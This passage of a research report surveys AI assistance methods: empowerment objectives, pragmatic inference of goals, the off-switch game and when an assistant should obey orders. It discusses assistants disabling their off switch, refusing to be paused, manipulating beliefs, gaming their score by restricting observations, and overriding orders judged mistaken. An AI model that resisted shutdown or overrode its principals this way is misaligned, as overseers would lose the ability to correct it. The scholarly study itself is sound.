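expected sum over time steps t of γᵗ × I(aₜ; s⁺ given sₜ)

where aₜ is the person's action, sₜ is the current state and s⁺ is the state at a random later moment, with distant moments less likely than near ones. Because the objective adds up influence over time, the assistant can spend a few steps clearing a path that will only be useful later. A version that considered just the next step did far worse.

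Calculating this directly would require the probability of every possible future. Myers and colleagues instead train neural networks to turn situations and futures into lists of numbers. One list represents the current state together with both players' actions, a second leaves out the person's action, and a third represents a future state. Training uses a matching exercise: given a batch of situations and a batch of futures, the networks learn to give high scores to the pairs that really occurred together. Subtracting the score without the person's action from the score with it then gives an estimate, up to a constant, of

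log (probability of this future given the person's action ÷ probability of this future without knowing it)

If the person visits four rooms equally often and has just headed for the kitchen, the ratio is 1 ÷ (1/4) = 4, and its base-2 logarithm is 2 bits. If every door is locked, the future is the same whatever the person tries, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

This quantity is the assistant's reward. The assistant acts alongside the person, the networks update on what happened, and a standard reinforcement learning method adjusts the assistant towards actions that raised the reward. These steps then repeat.

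The assistant never receives θ or the principal's reward, and training requires no prior over θ and no behaviour model. But the assistant must repeatedly observe the state, the principal's actions and what follows from them. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that a person's actions can be hard to observe in practice. They also caution that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might raise its score without helping. Someone must also decide which differences between states count, because even being able to rearrange the dust on a shelf gives a person an enormous number of distinguishable futures.

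### What the theory guarantees

Myers and colleagues prove that

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β ÷ e) × average reward

where e is about 2.718, β is the rationality parameter of the Boltzmann model, and the reward is on a scale from 0 to 1. If β = e, for example, an effective empowerment of 0.25 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. (The theorem uses natural logarithms, so these are not bits.)

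The proof assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, that every state can eventually be reached, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. It also assumes that the person's reward is drawn at random from a distribution that favours no state over any other. The theorem averages over that distribution, so its guarantee may not hold for a particular principal. The result is also only a lower bound, so raising empowerment could leave the actual reward unchanged.

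So the proof of the guarantee relies on a prior and a behaviour model that the training doesn't use. Far enough into the future, the direct effect of a single action wears off, and the action predicts what happens only because it reveals something about the reward the person is pursuing. The proof then puts an upper bound on how much a Boltzmann-rational person's actions can reveal.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, adapt the theorem to language models that act by themselves. They found that agents with higher effective empowerment also tended to do better at their tasks. This supports a link between influence and success, but an agent's own influence differs from the influence an assistant gives to somebody else.

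### Results in games

The first experiments used a small grid in which a simulated person walks to a goal and the assistant can move blocks out of the way. With two blocks, the new method performed about as well as AvE, an older method by Du and colleagues that estimates empowerment from random simulated moves. With five, seven or ten blocks, the new method did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved blocks at random.

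Myers and colleagues then used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Their simulated cook had learned to imitate human players. The rewards in three kitchens were:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

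The new method beat the random assistant by 21 to 40 per cent, a real but moderate gain. It also beat reward inference, but that baseline roughly tied with the random assistant in two kitchens and did much worse in the third. Reward inference was therefore a poor example of value inference here, and the new method's lead over it is weak evidence about a system like AssistanceZero. None of these experiments involved real people.

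Du and colleagues tested their method on people playing a spacecraft-landing game. Their assistant used the spread of simulated end points as a rough substitute for empowerment. It learned to steady the craft, and pilots landed successfully more often. An assistant that knew the landing site did at least as well, however.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply the idea to language models that suggest code. Programmers often find that a suggestion starts well and then commits them to something they didn't intend. The remedy is for the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a choice to make.

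To find that point in a training example, a language model estimates the probability of each successive piece of text. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.30, which give running products of 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.28. Only the last product falls below 0.8, about the threshold Ellis and colleagues used in simulation, so the assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

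Entropy is connected to empowerment because a choice's entropy limits how much influence it can have on the rest of the program. If the next line is almost certain, the programmer gives up almost no influence by letting the assistant write it. But a variable name may be hard to predict and still have no effect on the rest of the program, so the assistant will sometimes stop for choices that don't matter.

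In simulations where another language model played the programmer, the method raised the success rate by an average of 192 per cent over a baseline trained on ordinary completions. Eighteen people compared the assistant with an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions stopped at 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and 78 per cent of them said they would enjoy using the new assistant more. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent for the untrained version, and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

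The new assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and they were about half as long. People may simply have liked being interrupted less. The simulations partly address this, since baselines limited to 10 tokens solved fewer problems, but the user study can't separate the benefit of stopping at decisions from the benefit of making fewer, shorter suggestions. All the tasks were also competition-style puzzles, which differ a good deal from everyday programming.

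### When the principal wants the task finished

Some people want the job done and have no use for more options. In Du and colleagues' grid experiments, a person boxed in by four blocks always reached the goal with either of two assistants. The person took 4.8 steps on average with the empowerment assistant, and 2.6 with an assistant that inferred the goal from a list of two that included the right one.

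Inference did much worse when its list of possible goals was wrong (55 per cent success) or very long (50 per cent). The assistant sometimes pushed a block onto the real goal, and the person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence. Avoiding this is worth the extra steps, unless the goal is easy to guess.

A more serious conflict arises when finishing the task removes options. Baking a cake, for example, uses up flour, eggs and sugar that could have become many other things. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who choose to have a child and then have fewer places to go on holiday. They say an assistant shouldn't obstruct such a choice, but nothing in the objective prevents it from doing so.

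One reply is to add empowerment to an ordinary task reward, as Du and colleagues do, with a weight that the designer chooses. Ellis and colleagues answer instead that an assistant should finish whatever is predictable, because this brings the person to the next real decision sooner. That works for routine code, but it doesn't help somebody who wants a whole program and doesn't care how it works, because the assistant will keep stopping to let them choose.

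Proponents can also question whether getting what they want immediately serves people well. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, concludes that optimising for users' short-term satisfaction may inadvertently undermine their long-term empowerment. The study's notion of disempowerment is broader than a loss of influence measured in bits, so the study supports the aim of this approach more than the method.

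### When some options are worth more than others

Empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome, including those nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes an example with four possible goals and a board of seven useless switches. For three steps, the assistant can let the person either flip switches or pursue goals. With the switches, the person can flip one or do nothing at each step, which allows 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits. With the goals, the person can reach one of the four at any of the three steps, or reach none, which allows 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switches and blocks every goal.

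Effective empowerment gives a better answer here. Somebody who cares only about the four goals never touches the switches, so the board gives them no effective empowerment. Working goals give them 2 bits if each goal is equally likely. Myers and colleagues make the same point more generally when they say their objective concerns the states a person wants to reach, not all states. This defence is weaker if people who can't reach their goal flip switches out of boredom.

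Both versions also leave out whether the outcome is the right one. In the office-supplies game, the principal's own two items always change the final pile, so the principal's three moves lead to three different piles under each of the assistant's 27 possible rules. Every rule therefore gives the principal the same empowerment, log₂ 3 or about 1.58 bits. This is true even though, with a principal who acts as if alone, the best rule earns 67.5 and the rule that always makes 90 of the other item earns 22.5. The game is an unusually hard test of this approach because it ends before the principal can do anything with the supplies. But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that swapping which goal leads to which outcome doesn't change the mutual information, even if the person then never gets what they were trying to get.

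Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, respond by measuring whether people can attain goals. For each possible goal g, they estimate C_g, the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power is then

log₂ (sum over all goals g of C_g^ζ)

where ζ is above 1, and they suggest 2. A person who can reliably attain any of k goals has log₂ k bits, as before. But with ζ = 2, two certain goals are worth 1 bit and four goals with even odds are worth 0, so reliability counts for more than variety. Useless switches add nothing if no goal on the list involves them, and an interface that always delivers the wrong outcome scores no better than one that doesn't work.

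With this repair, the assistant needs a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one, which the original proposal did without. It still forms no belief about which goal the person has. The formula also gives every goal the same weight. If each room counts as one goal, and the assistant can unlock either the room with somebody's insulin or two empty storerooms, it unlocks the storerooms.

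### When one person's influence reduces another's

An assistant that increases its principal's influence may reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one user in small grids that also contained a bystander. They then checked whether the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

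| What the assistant can do | Empowerment assistant | Goal-inferring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each percentage is the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost influence. In one layout, the empowerment assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

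Inferring the user's goal was no safer, and was much worse once the assistant could freeze people. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander as noise to eliminate. The empowerment assistant assumed that the bystander moves at random when it calculated the user's influence, so it had less reason to interfere. If that explanation is right, the low figure of 27 per cent is partly due to this modelling choice and might not carry over to other empowerment assistants.

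One remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander. The bystander gained influence in 52 per cent of them and had no significant change in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly. They also note that there is no obvious way to decide how much weight to give each person.

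Heitzig and Potham choose a formula that favours whoever has least. If each person h has I_h bits of power, the total is

−log₂ (sum over people h of 2^(−ξ × I_h))

where ξ sets the strength of the preference for equality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a total of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the total falls to about −0.09, and no increase in the first person's power can bring it above zero. Such an assistant would sometimes take options away from its own user for the sake of a stranger. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), lists this kind of redistribution among the likely side effects, along with manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused.

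## Whether actions can carry enough information

Nearly every approach so far, except empowerment, relies on the principal's actions to show the assistant how to help. An action earns some reward and can also change what the assistant believes, but the action that earns the most reward may give the assistant no information. For example, if someone who wants soup starts by slicing bread, and would start making a sandwich the same way, the assistant can't tell which one they want.

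How much an action conveys depends on how the principal chooses it and how the assistant interprets it. A *literal* principal acts as if alone, and a *literal* assistant assumes its principal does so. A *pedagogic* principal chooses actions partly to inform the assistant, and a *pragmatic* assistant expects this. The word "pragmatic" comes from linguistics, where listeners make similar inferences about speakers. Someone who hears that some of the guests have arrived concludes that others haven't, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all".

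### Teaching in the office-supplies game

Suppose the office-supplies assistant interprets the principal's actions literally. If the principal makes two of one item, the assistant makes 90 of that item, as before. If the principal makes one of each, the assistant concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

A principal who knows these responses can add the assistant's output to their own:

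- Two paperclips lead to a total reward of 2θ + 90θ = 92θ.
- One of each leads to 1 + 50 = 51.
- Two staples lead to 92(1 − θ).

Making one of each is the best move when its total, 51, is at least as large as both of the other totals. That requires θ to be from 41/92 to 51/92, or about 0.446 to 0.554. At θ = 0.49, making one of each on the principal's own turn is worth 0.02 less than making two staples, which would be worth 1.02. But the assistant then makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

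The assistant has no reason to change its responses to this pedagogic principal. Two paperclips now imply an average θ of 0.777, so 90 paperclips are worth 69.9, and one of each still implies an average of 0.5. Neither player can gain by changing its policy, so the two policies form an equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that acting like an expert who works alone isn't always the best way to teach, even when the assistant expects the principal to act that way.

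When the principal teaches, θ lies outside the middle range with probability 82/92, and the total then averages 71.5. When θ lies inside that range, the total is 51. The overall average is 82/92 × 71.5 + 10/92 × 51, or about 69.27.

| How they play | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Principal acts as if alone | 69.00 |
| Principal teaches | 69.27 |
| Assistant knows θ | 69.28 |

Teaching closes about 98 per cent of the gap between the top and bottom rows. The rest remains because the principal has to give something up to teach. At θ = 0.555, for example, 50 of each would be a slightly better response than 90 paperclips, but the principal would lose more by asking for it than the assistant would gain.

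Teaching adds little because a literal principal's move already conveys almost everything the assistant needs. A literal assistant also gives the same responses here as a pragmatic one.

### Teaching in early simulations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a navigation task in 2016. A simulated principal steered a robot around a grid for half of the time, and the robot then collected reward by itself from a random starting point. A principal who maximised reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A principal who also tried to inform the robot visited other good spots. Across 500 random reward functions in each condition, the robot's regret, measured against a robot that knew θ, was significantly lower after the informative demonstrations.

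In later simulations, the assistant could expect the principal to teach it. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) simulated a cook and a robot preparing one of four recipes, when only the cook knew which one. When the cook was moderately noisy (β = 5), a pedagogic cook, who acted to teach, and a pragmatic robot, which expected this, succeeded 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a literal pair. With a very noisy cook (β = 1), the rates were 29 and 24 per cent. A principal who often acts at random can't send clear signals, however carefully the assistant interprets them.

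Even doing nothing can convey what a person wants. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot helping a cook who wants either a sandwich or soup. Both need meat and bread, but only soup needs tomatoes. In the best pair of policies, the cook prepares tomatoes for soup and waits for a sandwich. Waiting wastes a turn, but the robot can infer that the cook wants a sandwich, because they would have prepared tomatoes if they had wanted soup.

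Such signals work only if both players give them the same meaning. In the office-supplies game, the players could agree that two staples mean "make paperclips" and two paperclips mean "make staples". This is also an equilibrium, because once the assistant responds this way, a principal who wants paperclips should make staples. But it earns about 68.28, less than the 69.00 from not teaching. If the principal uses the natural code and the assistant uses the reversed one, the total falls to about 25.

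Fisac and colleagues make the same point with a blue and a red button, either of which could mean "pick up the red object". They expect people to settle on the more obvious pairing, which game theorists call a *focal point*.

### A ceiling on what literal inference can conclude

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac present a task in which a literal assistant can leave its principal with no way to succeed. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two four-block shapes, and only the person knows which one they want. The person doesn't care where the shape stands or which way it faces, so the first block gives the robot no information about which shape they want. The robot places the second block on top of the first, which suits both shapes.

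The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. One shape, which I'll call wide, needs both blocks at the side.

The other, the tall one, needs one block on top and one at the side, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1.

A literal principal who wants the wide shape always places the third block at the side. One who wants the tall shape has no reason to prefer either position, so they choose the side half the time. If the robot's prior belief in the wide shape is b, its belief after seeing a block at the side is

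b ÷ (b + (1 − b) × 1/2) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

With a prior of 0.25, the belief rises only to 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.40. The robot still assigns a higher probability to the tall shape, so it places the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person places the third block on top instead, the robot assigns probability 1 to the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side, so the person gets the tall shape either way. The same happens for any prior below 1/3, the prior at which the formula gives a belief of 1/2.

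Assuming a more rational principal can't raise the robot's belief above 2b ÷ (1 + b), because that formula already describes a perfectly rational one. The belief only approaches this limit as the assumed β rises. More generally, suppose an action is one of k equally good actions for the true goal and one of m for the only other possible goal. A literal assistant's belief in the true goal then can't rise above mb ÷ (mb + k(1 − b)).

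Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the literal robot *incorrigible* in the short term, meaning that the person can't correct its mistake in time. The person can't do so partly because the model leaves out other ways to object. A real person might remove the robot's block, as the Minecraft players did with blocks that AssistanceZero had misplaced.

### How teaching removes the ceiling

Now suppose the principal thinks about how a literal robot would respond, and expects it to make occasional mistakes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac model these mistakes with a Boltzmann rule, which has its own β for the robot. With a robot β of 1 and a prior of 0.25, the literal robot follows a block at the side with another at the side 40 per cent of the time. It follows a block on top with another on top only 12 per cent of the time. The principal can therefore expect these rewards:

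| Shape the principal wants | Third block at the side | Third block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall | 1.20 | 1.76 |

A principal who wants the tall shape is no longer indifferent and places the block on top, because the literal robot is then less likely to make a mistake. Only a principal who wants the wide shape still chooses the side. A pragmatic robot that follows this reasoning can therefore treat a block at the side as proof that the principal wants the wide shape, even if it initially gave this a very low probability.

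That certainty requires a principal who always picks the better option, however small the difference. In the same example, the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape rises from 0.25 to 0.55 if the principal's β is 2, to 0.86 if it is 5, and to 0.99 if it is 10.

The signal also depends on the principal expecting the literal robot to make mistakes. If it never made any, a principal who wants the tall shape would get it either way and would be indifferent again. With a robot β of 10 instead of 1, even a principal with a β of 10 would raise the pragmatic robot's belief only to 0.32, below the literal ceiling of 0.40. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that for priors below 1/3, the principal's β has to grow exponentially with the robot's β to keep the signal clear. The designer can choose a low β for the imagined robot, but this helps only if real people act as though they had a similarly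 unreliable robot in mind.

### Games in which one round is enough

The reasoning above starts with a literal principal and a literal assistant. A pedagogic principal then responds to the literal assistant, and a pragmatic assistant responds to the pedagogic principal. In many games, the players could do better by continuing this process. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round is enough in *action-separable* games, which meet two conditions:

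- For each goal, the pedagogic principal's best actions are not among the best actions for any other goal.
- These actions cost nothing, so the players can still earn as much as if the assistant had known the goal from the start.

The principal's first action reveals the goal without any loss of reward, so the players earn as much as they would with a value-informed assistant. No pair of policies can earn more, so neither player can gain by changing policy, and the two policies also form an equilibrium.

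The block task meets both conditions, but the office-supplies game meets neither, since it has more values of θ than moves and teaching at θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02. Teaching can still work very well in such games, as the total of 69.27 shows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

A program can check the conditions and work out the signals in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player. This takes far less computation than planning over every belief the assistant might form. If the game isn't action-separable, the program returns no signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games in which several goals share a signal to future work.

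In their experiments, they calculate the robot's belief in the block task for a range of priors and values of β. The literal robot's belief levels off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic robot's belief approaches 1 as the principal's β rises, even from a prior of 0.01. No people took part, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show that people would teach this way.

### Whether people teach

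People change their behaviour when they know somebody is learning from it. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, asked online participants to move through a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some costly. Some simply did the task. Others were told that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that their bonus would depend on that person's score.

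Participants who were demonstrating the task visited a wider variety of safe colours than those who were just doing it, and they returned to tiles they had already visited more often (1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10). A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the rewards more accurately from the demonstrators' moves, although it assumed that nobody was teaching.

This is good evidence that people can teach through their actions when they have a reason to. It is weaker evidence about everyday assistance, because the instructions told participants about the learner, who was supposedly a person.

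### The risk of expecting a teacher

A pragmatic assistant can misread a principal who isn't teaching. In the block task, a literal principal who wants the tall shape places the third block at the side half the time. The pragmatic robot takes this as a request for the wide shape and completes the wrong one. With a prior of 0.25 on the wide shape and perfectly rational players, the chances of completing the right shape are:

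| | Literal principal | Pedagogic principal |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 75% | 75% |
| Pragmatic robot | 62.5% | 100% |

The literal robot always completes the tall shape, which is right 75 per cent of the time. With a literal principal, the pragmatic robot is right whenever the principal wants the wide shape and half the time when they want the tall one. It is therefore right 25 + 37.5 = 62.5 per cent of the time.

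Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this pattern holds in any game where both players receive the same reward. A pragmatic assistant with a literal principal never does better than a literal assistant with a pedagogic principal. The proof takes three steps:

1. Teaching a literal assistant does at least as well as not teaching it, since otherwise the principal wouldn't bother.
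2. With a literal principal, a literal assistant does at least as well as any other, because it is the best response to that principal.
3. A pragmatic assistant with a literal principal therefore does no better than a literal pair, which does no better than a literal assistant with a pedagogic principal.

The literal assistant therefore has the better worst case, but which assistant does better on average depends on how many principals teach. In the table, the pragmatic robot gains 25 percentage points with a pedagogic principal and loses 12.5 with a literal one, so it does better overall if more than a third of principals teach. If the prior on the wide shape is only 5 per cent, the pragmatic robot has less to gain, and the threshold rises to about 89 per cent. When the prior is above a third, both robots make the same moves, so the choice between them doesn't matter.

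Malik and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their cooking simulations. With noisy principals, an assistant that expected noisy teaching succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the principal taught and 41 per cent when the principal did not. An assistant that expected a noisy literal principal succeeded 75 per cent of the time in the first case and 48 per cent in the second. By these figures, expecting to be taught gives a higher success rate overall if more than about a quarter of principals teach. But a literal assistant that assumed a perfectly rational principal also succeeded 97 per cent of the time with noisy teachers, so an assistant may not need to be pragmatic to benefit from teaching.

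### The test on human demonstrations

Milli and Dragan also tested both kinds of robot on the coloured-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected. Each robot had to guess the true reward function out of eight. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, although that difference wasn't significant.

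One reason is that people told to teach don't all do so in the way the pedagogic model predicts. The literal model described 30 per cent of them better than the pedagogic model did. In simulations with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's barely changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate in these simulations, so people must also have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways.

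Giving the pragmatic robot a model that predicted people's moves better didn't help. Milli and Dragan explain that a model can improve at predicting actions while getting worse at inferring goals. In their nine-observation example, one model gives the observed actions four times the probability that another does, but gives the true goals a lower probability (0.125 compared with 0.148). The example is somewhat artificial, because both models assume the two goals are equally likely when one occurs twice as often as the other in the data. But the general concern is reasonable, since a model may become better at predicting habits unrelated to θ and worse at predicting the few actions that distinguish one value of θ from another.

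These results are a good reason not to assume that people teach as the standard model predicts. They don't show which assistant would be more helpful, because the test scored the robot's guesses, not the reward a person and a robot earned together, and the demonstrators never saw how a robot responded.

### The reply from 2026

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. In the block task with a prior of 0.25, a person who wants the wide shape can never get it from a literal robot, however well they understand the robot. With a pragmatic robot, they can get either shape by choosing where to place one block. A person who wants the tall shape and gets the wide one by mistake can learn to place the block on top next time.

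The standard in this reply is what a principal could achieve with the assistant, whereas Milli and Dragan's test measures how well the assistant interprets what people already do. Both standards are reasonable. The reply is more convincing for an assistant people use every day than for one they use once, but it depends on people noticing how the assistant interprets them and adjusting. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac offer no evidence that people do this.

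Milli and Dragan suggest making people better teachers instead, perhaps by building simpler robots that are easier to teach. Feedback from the assistant can also help people teach better. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, had people teach a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards, such as putting red cards in one bin and blue cards in the other. Teachers may keep showing cards that fit the rule and neglect those that would eliminate alternatives, such as sorting by shape. One version of the learner tracked what the teacher probably thought it knew, and pointed out when another rule was still possible. In data from 30 participants, people chose significantly more informative cards with this learner.

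An assistant can also arrange for the principal's next action to be more informative. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*

A 2026 paper describes a cooking robot that first does work useful for several possible meals, which encourages the person to take a step that only one of those meals needs.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would have people work with either a literal or a pragmatic assistant on a task where the two respond differently. The block task would work as long as people want the wide shape less than a third of the time. Half of each group would learn beforehand that the assistant tries to infer their goal from their moves. Each person would play many rounds, see what the assistant does, and receive a reward for finished shapes.

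The first few rounds would show how many people teach without practice. With a prior of 0.25, the pragmatic and literal robots break even when a third of people teach. If Milli and Dragan's figures carried over, about 70 per cent of people told to teach would do so, which favours the pragmatic robot. Among people just doing the task, the pedagogic model was the better description of only about 10 per cent, which favours the literal robot. But those figures come from a different task, in which people thought their learner was another person.

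Later rounds would test the 2026 reply. If people learn to place the block on top when they want the tall shape, the pragmatic robot's errors should become rarer, while the literal robot would keep failing everyone who wants the wide shape. If people don't learn this, the pragmatic robot's extra control is of little practical use to them. The experiment should also record how often each person fails, because the average could be good even if a few people never get what they want.

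Existing studies cover parts of this design. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot in which people cooked with both a literal and a pragmatic virtual robot. They report some encouraging signs that people taught and that the pragmatic robot made better use of the teaching, but they call the study very preliminary. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) describes a way to test whether teaching skills last. After a period in which a robot arm guides their teaching, people teach it again, and then teach it a similar task they have had no guidance on. Adding such a transfer task to the block experiment would show whether people had learned how to teach an assistant or had only memorised where to put one block.

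## What to do when the principal's actions are mistaken

A principal who wants the tall shape and understands the robot perfectly may still put the block in the wrong place. So far, this report has treated such mistakes mostly as noise that makes a signal harder to read. But an assistant that suspects a mistake also has to decide whether to go along with it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this decision to a single proposal. The assistant is considering an action worth U to the principal, and only the principal knows U. The assistant can act without asking, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and wait for the principal to either let it proceed or switch it off.

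Suppose the assistant wants to delete what look like duplicate photos. Deleting them is worth +10 if they are all duplicates, which has probability 0.7, and −20 if some are not, which has probability 0.3. Going ahead is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the assistant waits for approval from a principal who never makes mistakes, the principal approves only the good deletions, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

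Now suppose the principal gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the deletion is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e

This is greater than 1 as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent. At 50 per cent the principal does no better than a coin toss, so this assistant should defer to almost anybody whose judgement is better than chance.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a faultless principal is never worse than the other two options. Waiting is strictly better if the assistant thinks U could be positive or negative, even if it is 99 per cent sure that U is positive, because a faultless principal vetoes only bad proposals.

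If the principal can err, whether the assistant should wait depends heavily on how confident it is. If the deletion is good with probability 0.95, going ahead is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so the assistant should wait only if the principal's error rate, e, is below about 9.5 per cent. An assistant that is certain of U should defer only to a principal who never errs. Refusing to defer is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler shouldn't have an off switch.

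A designer could make an assistant defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but the assistant may then wait when acting would be better. Suppose the deletion is good with probability 0.95, the designer makes the assistant believe the probability is 0.7, and the principal errs 20 per cent of the time. The assistant waits and averages 7.4, when acting immediately would have averaged 8.5. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this kind of loss was larger when the assistant had more actions to choose from.

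*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to an assistant that has to estimate the principal's preferences from a signal, as a machine learning system would. Under several models of a principal with limited rationality, the assistant leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences. This is a reason not to build assistants on learning methods that output a single best guess with no measure of uncertainty.

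### Errors that depend on the stakes

A constant error rate is a simplification. In the original paper, the principal follows the Boltzmann model and so makes fewer errors when more is at stake. With β = 0.1, the principal wrongly vetoes a deletion worth +10 about 27 per cent of the time, but wrongly approves one worth −20 only 12 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 4.4, compared with 4.1 under a constant error rate with the same average, 22 per cent.

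If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

σ² × (average slope of the approval curve) − |μ| × (probability that the principal overrules the assistant)

The approval curve gives the probability that the principal approves at each value of U, and its slope measures how strongly approval responds to U. The second term is the assistant's expected loss from being overruled at random. Waiting is worthwhile when the principal's answer is informative enough to offset this loss.

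All of this assumes that asking doesn't burden the principal. If the time and annoyance of each question reduce the principal's utility by c, waiting is better than deleting the photos immediately only when 6 − 13e is greater than c. If c is above 6, asking is worse than going ahead even when the principal never makes mistakes. The game also assumes that the assistant can learn about U only from the principal's answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an assistant with another source of information might have a reason to disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

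### Obeying orders or inferring what is behind them

In the off-switch game, the assistant proposes an action and the principal judges it, but more often the principal gives an order and the assistant decides whether to follow it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a long series of such orders. Each action has several features, and θ, which stays fixed, represents how much the principal cares about each one. The principal usually orders the best action but sometimes a worse one. The paper compares an assistant that always obeys with one that estimates θ from all the orders so far and then takes the best action under that estimate.

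Suppose a drinks machine's owner is equally likely to prefer coffee or tea, and presses the wrong button 20 per cent of the time. An obedient machine, which serves whatever is ordered, is right 80 per cent of the time. A machine that serves the drink ordered most often so far is no more accurate on the first order, but it is right 90 per cent of the time by the third order and 94 per cent by the fifth.

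If the owner presses the wrong button 40 per cent of the time, an obedient machine earns 0.6 per drink. The other machine could eventually gain 0.4 per drink instead of 0.2, but it learns more slowly and is still right only 68 per cent of the time on the fifth order. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the assistant chose among ten actions with ten features. Less rational principals had more to gain from an assistant that sometimes disobeyed, but the gains took longer to appear.

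They also prove that the best inferring assistant's expected reward is never lower than an obedient one's in any round, because obeying is always one of its options. If the principal is perfectly rational, the best assistant always obeys. Otherwise, it eventually follows orders only when they are right.

### When the model leaves something out

The proof assumes that the assistant's model is correct. Suppose the owner of the drinks machine actually likes coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon. If the machine ignores the time of day, it will treat the less frequent order as a mistake and keep serving the wrong drink. The obedient machine would still be right 80 per cent of the time.

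The assistant's model may even be unable to explain some orders. Suppose the commuter from the earlier example can take a 25-minute metro, a 40-minute tram past a bookshop or a 60-minute bus, and she orders a tram ticket. If travel time is the only feature in the assistant's model, no value of θ makes the tram best, because someone who dislikes travelling should take the metro and someone who enjoys it should take the bus. The assistant will therefore never buy her the ticket, however often she asks.

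In simulations by Milli and colleagues, assistants whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could earn less than an obedient assistant. Irrelevant features did much less harm. They made the assistant more obedient than necessary, but it still did better than a purely obedient one and eventually gained as much as it would have with the right model. This is a good reason to give an assistant too many features rather than too few.

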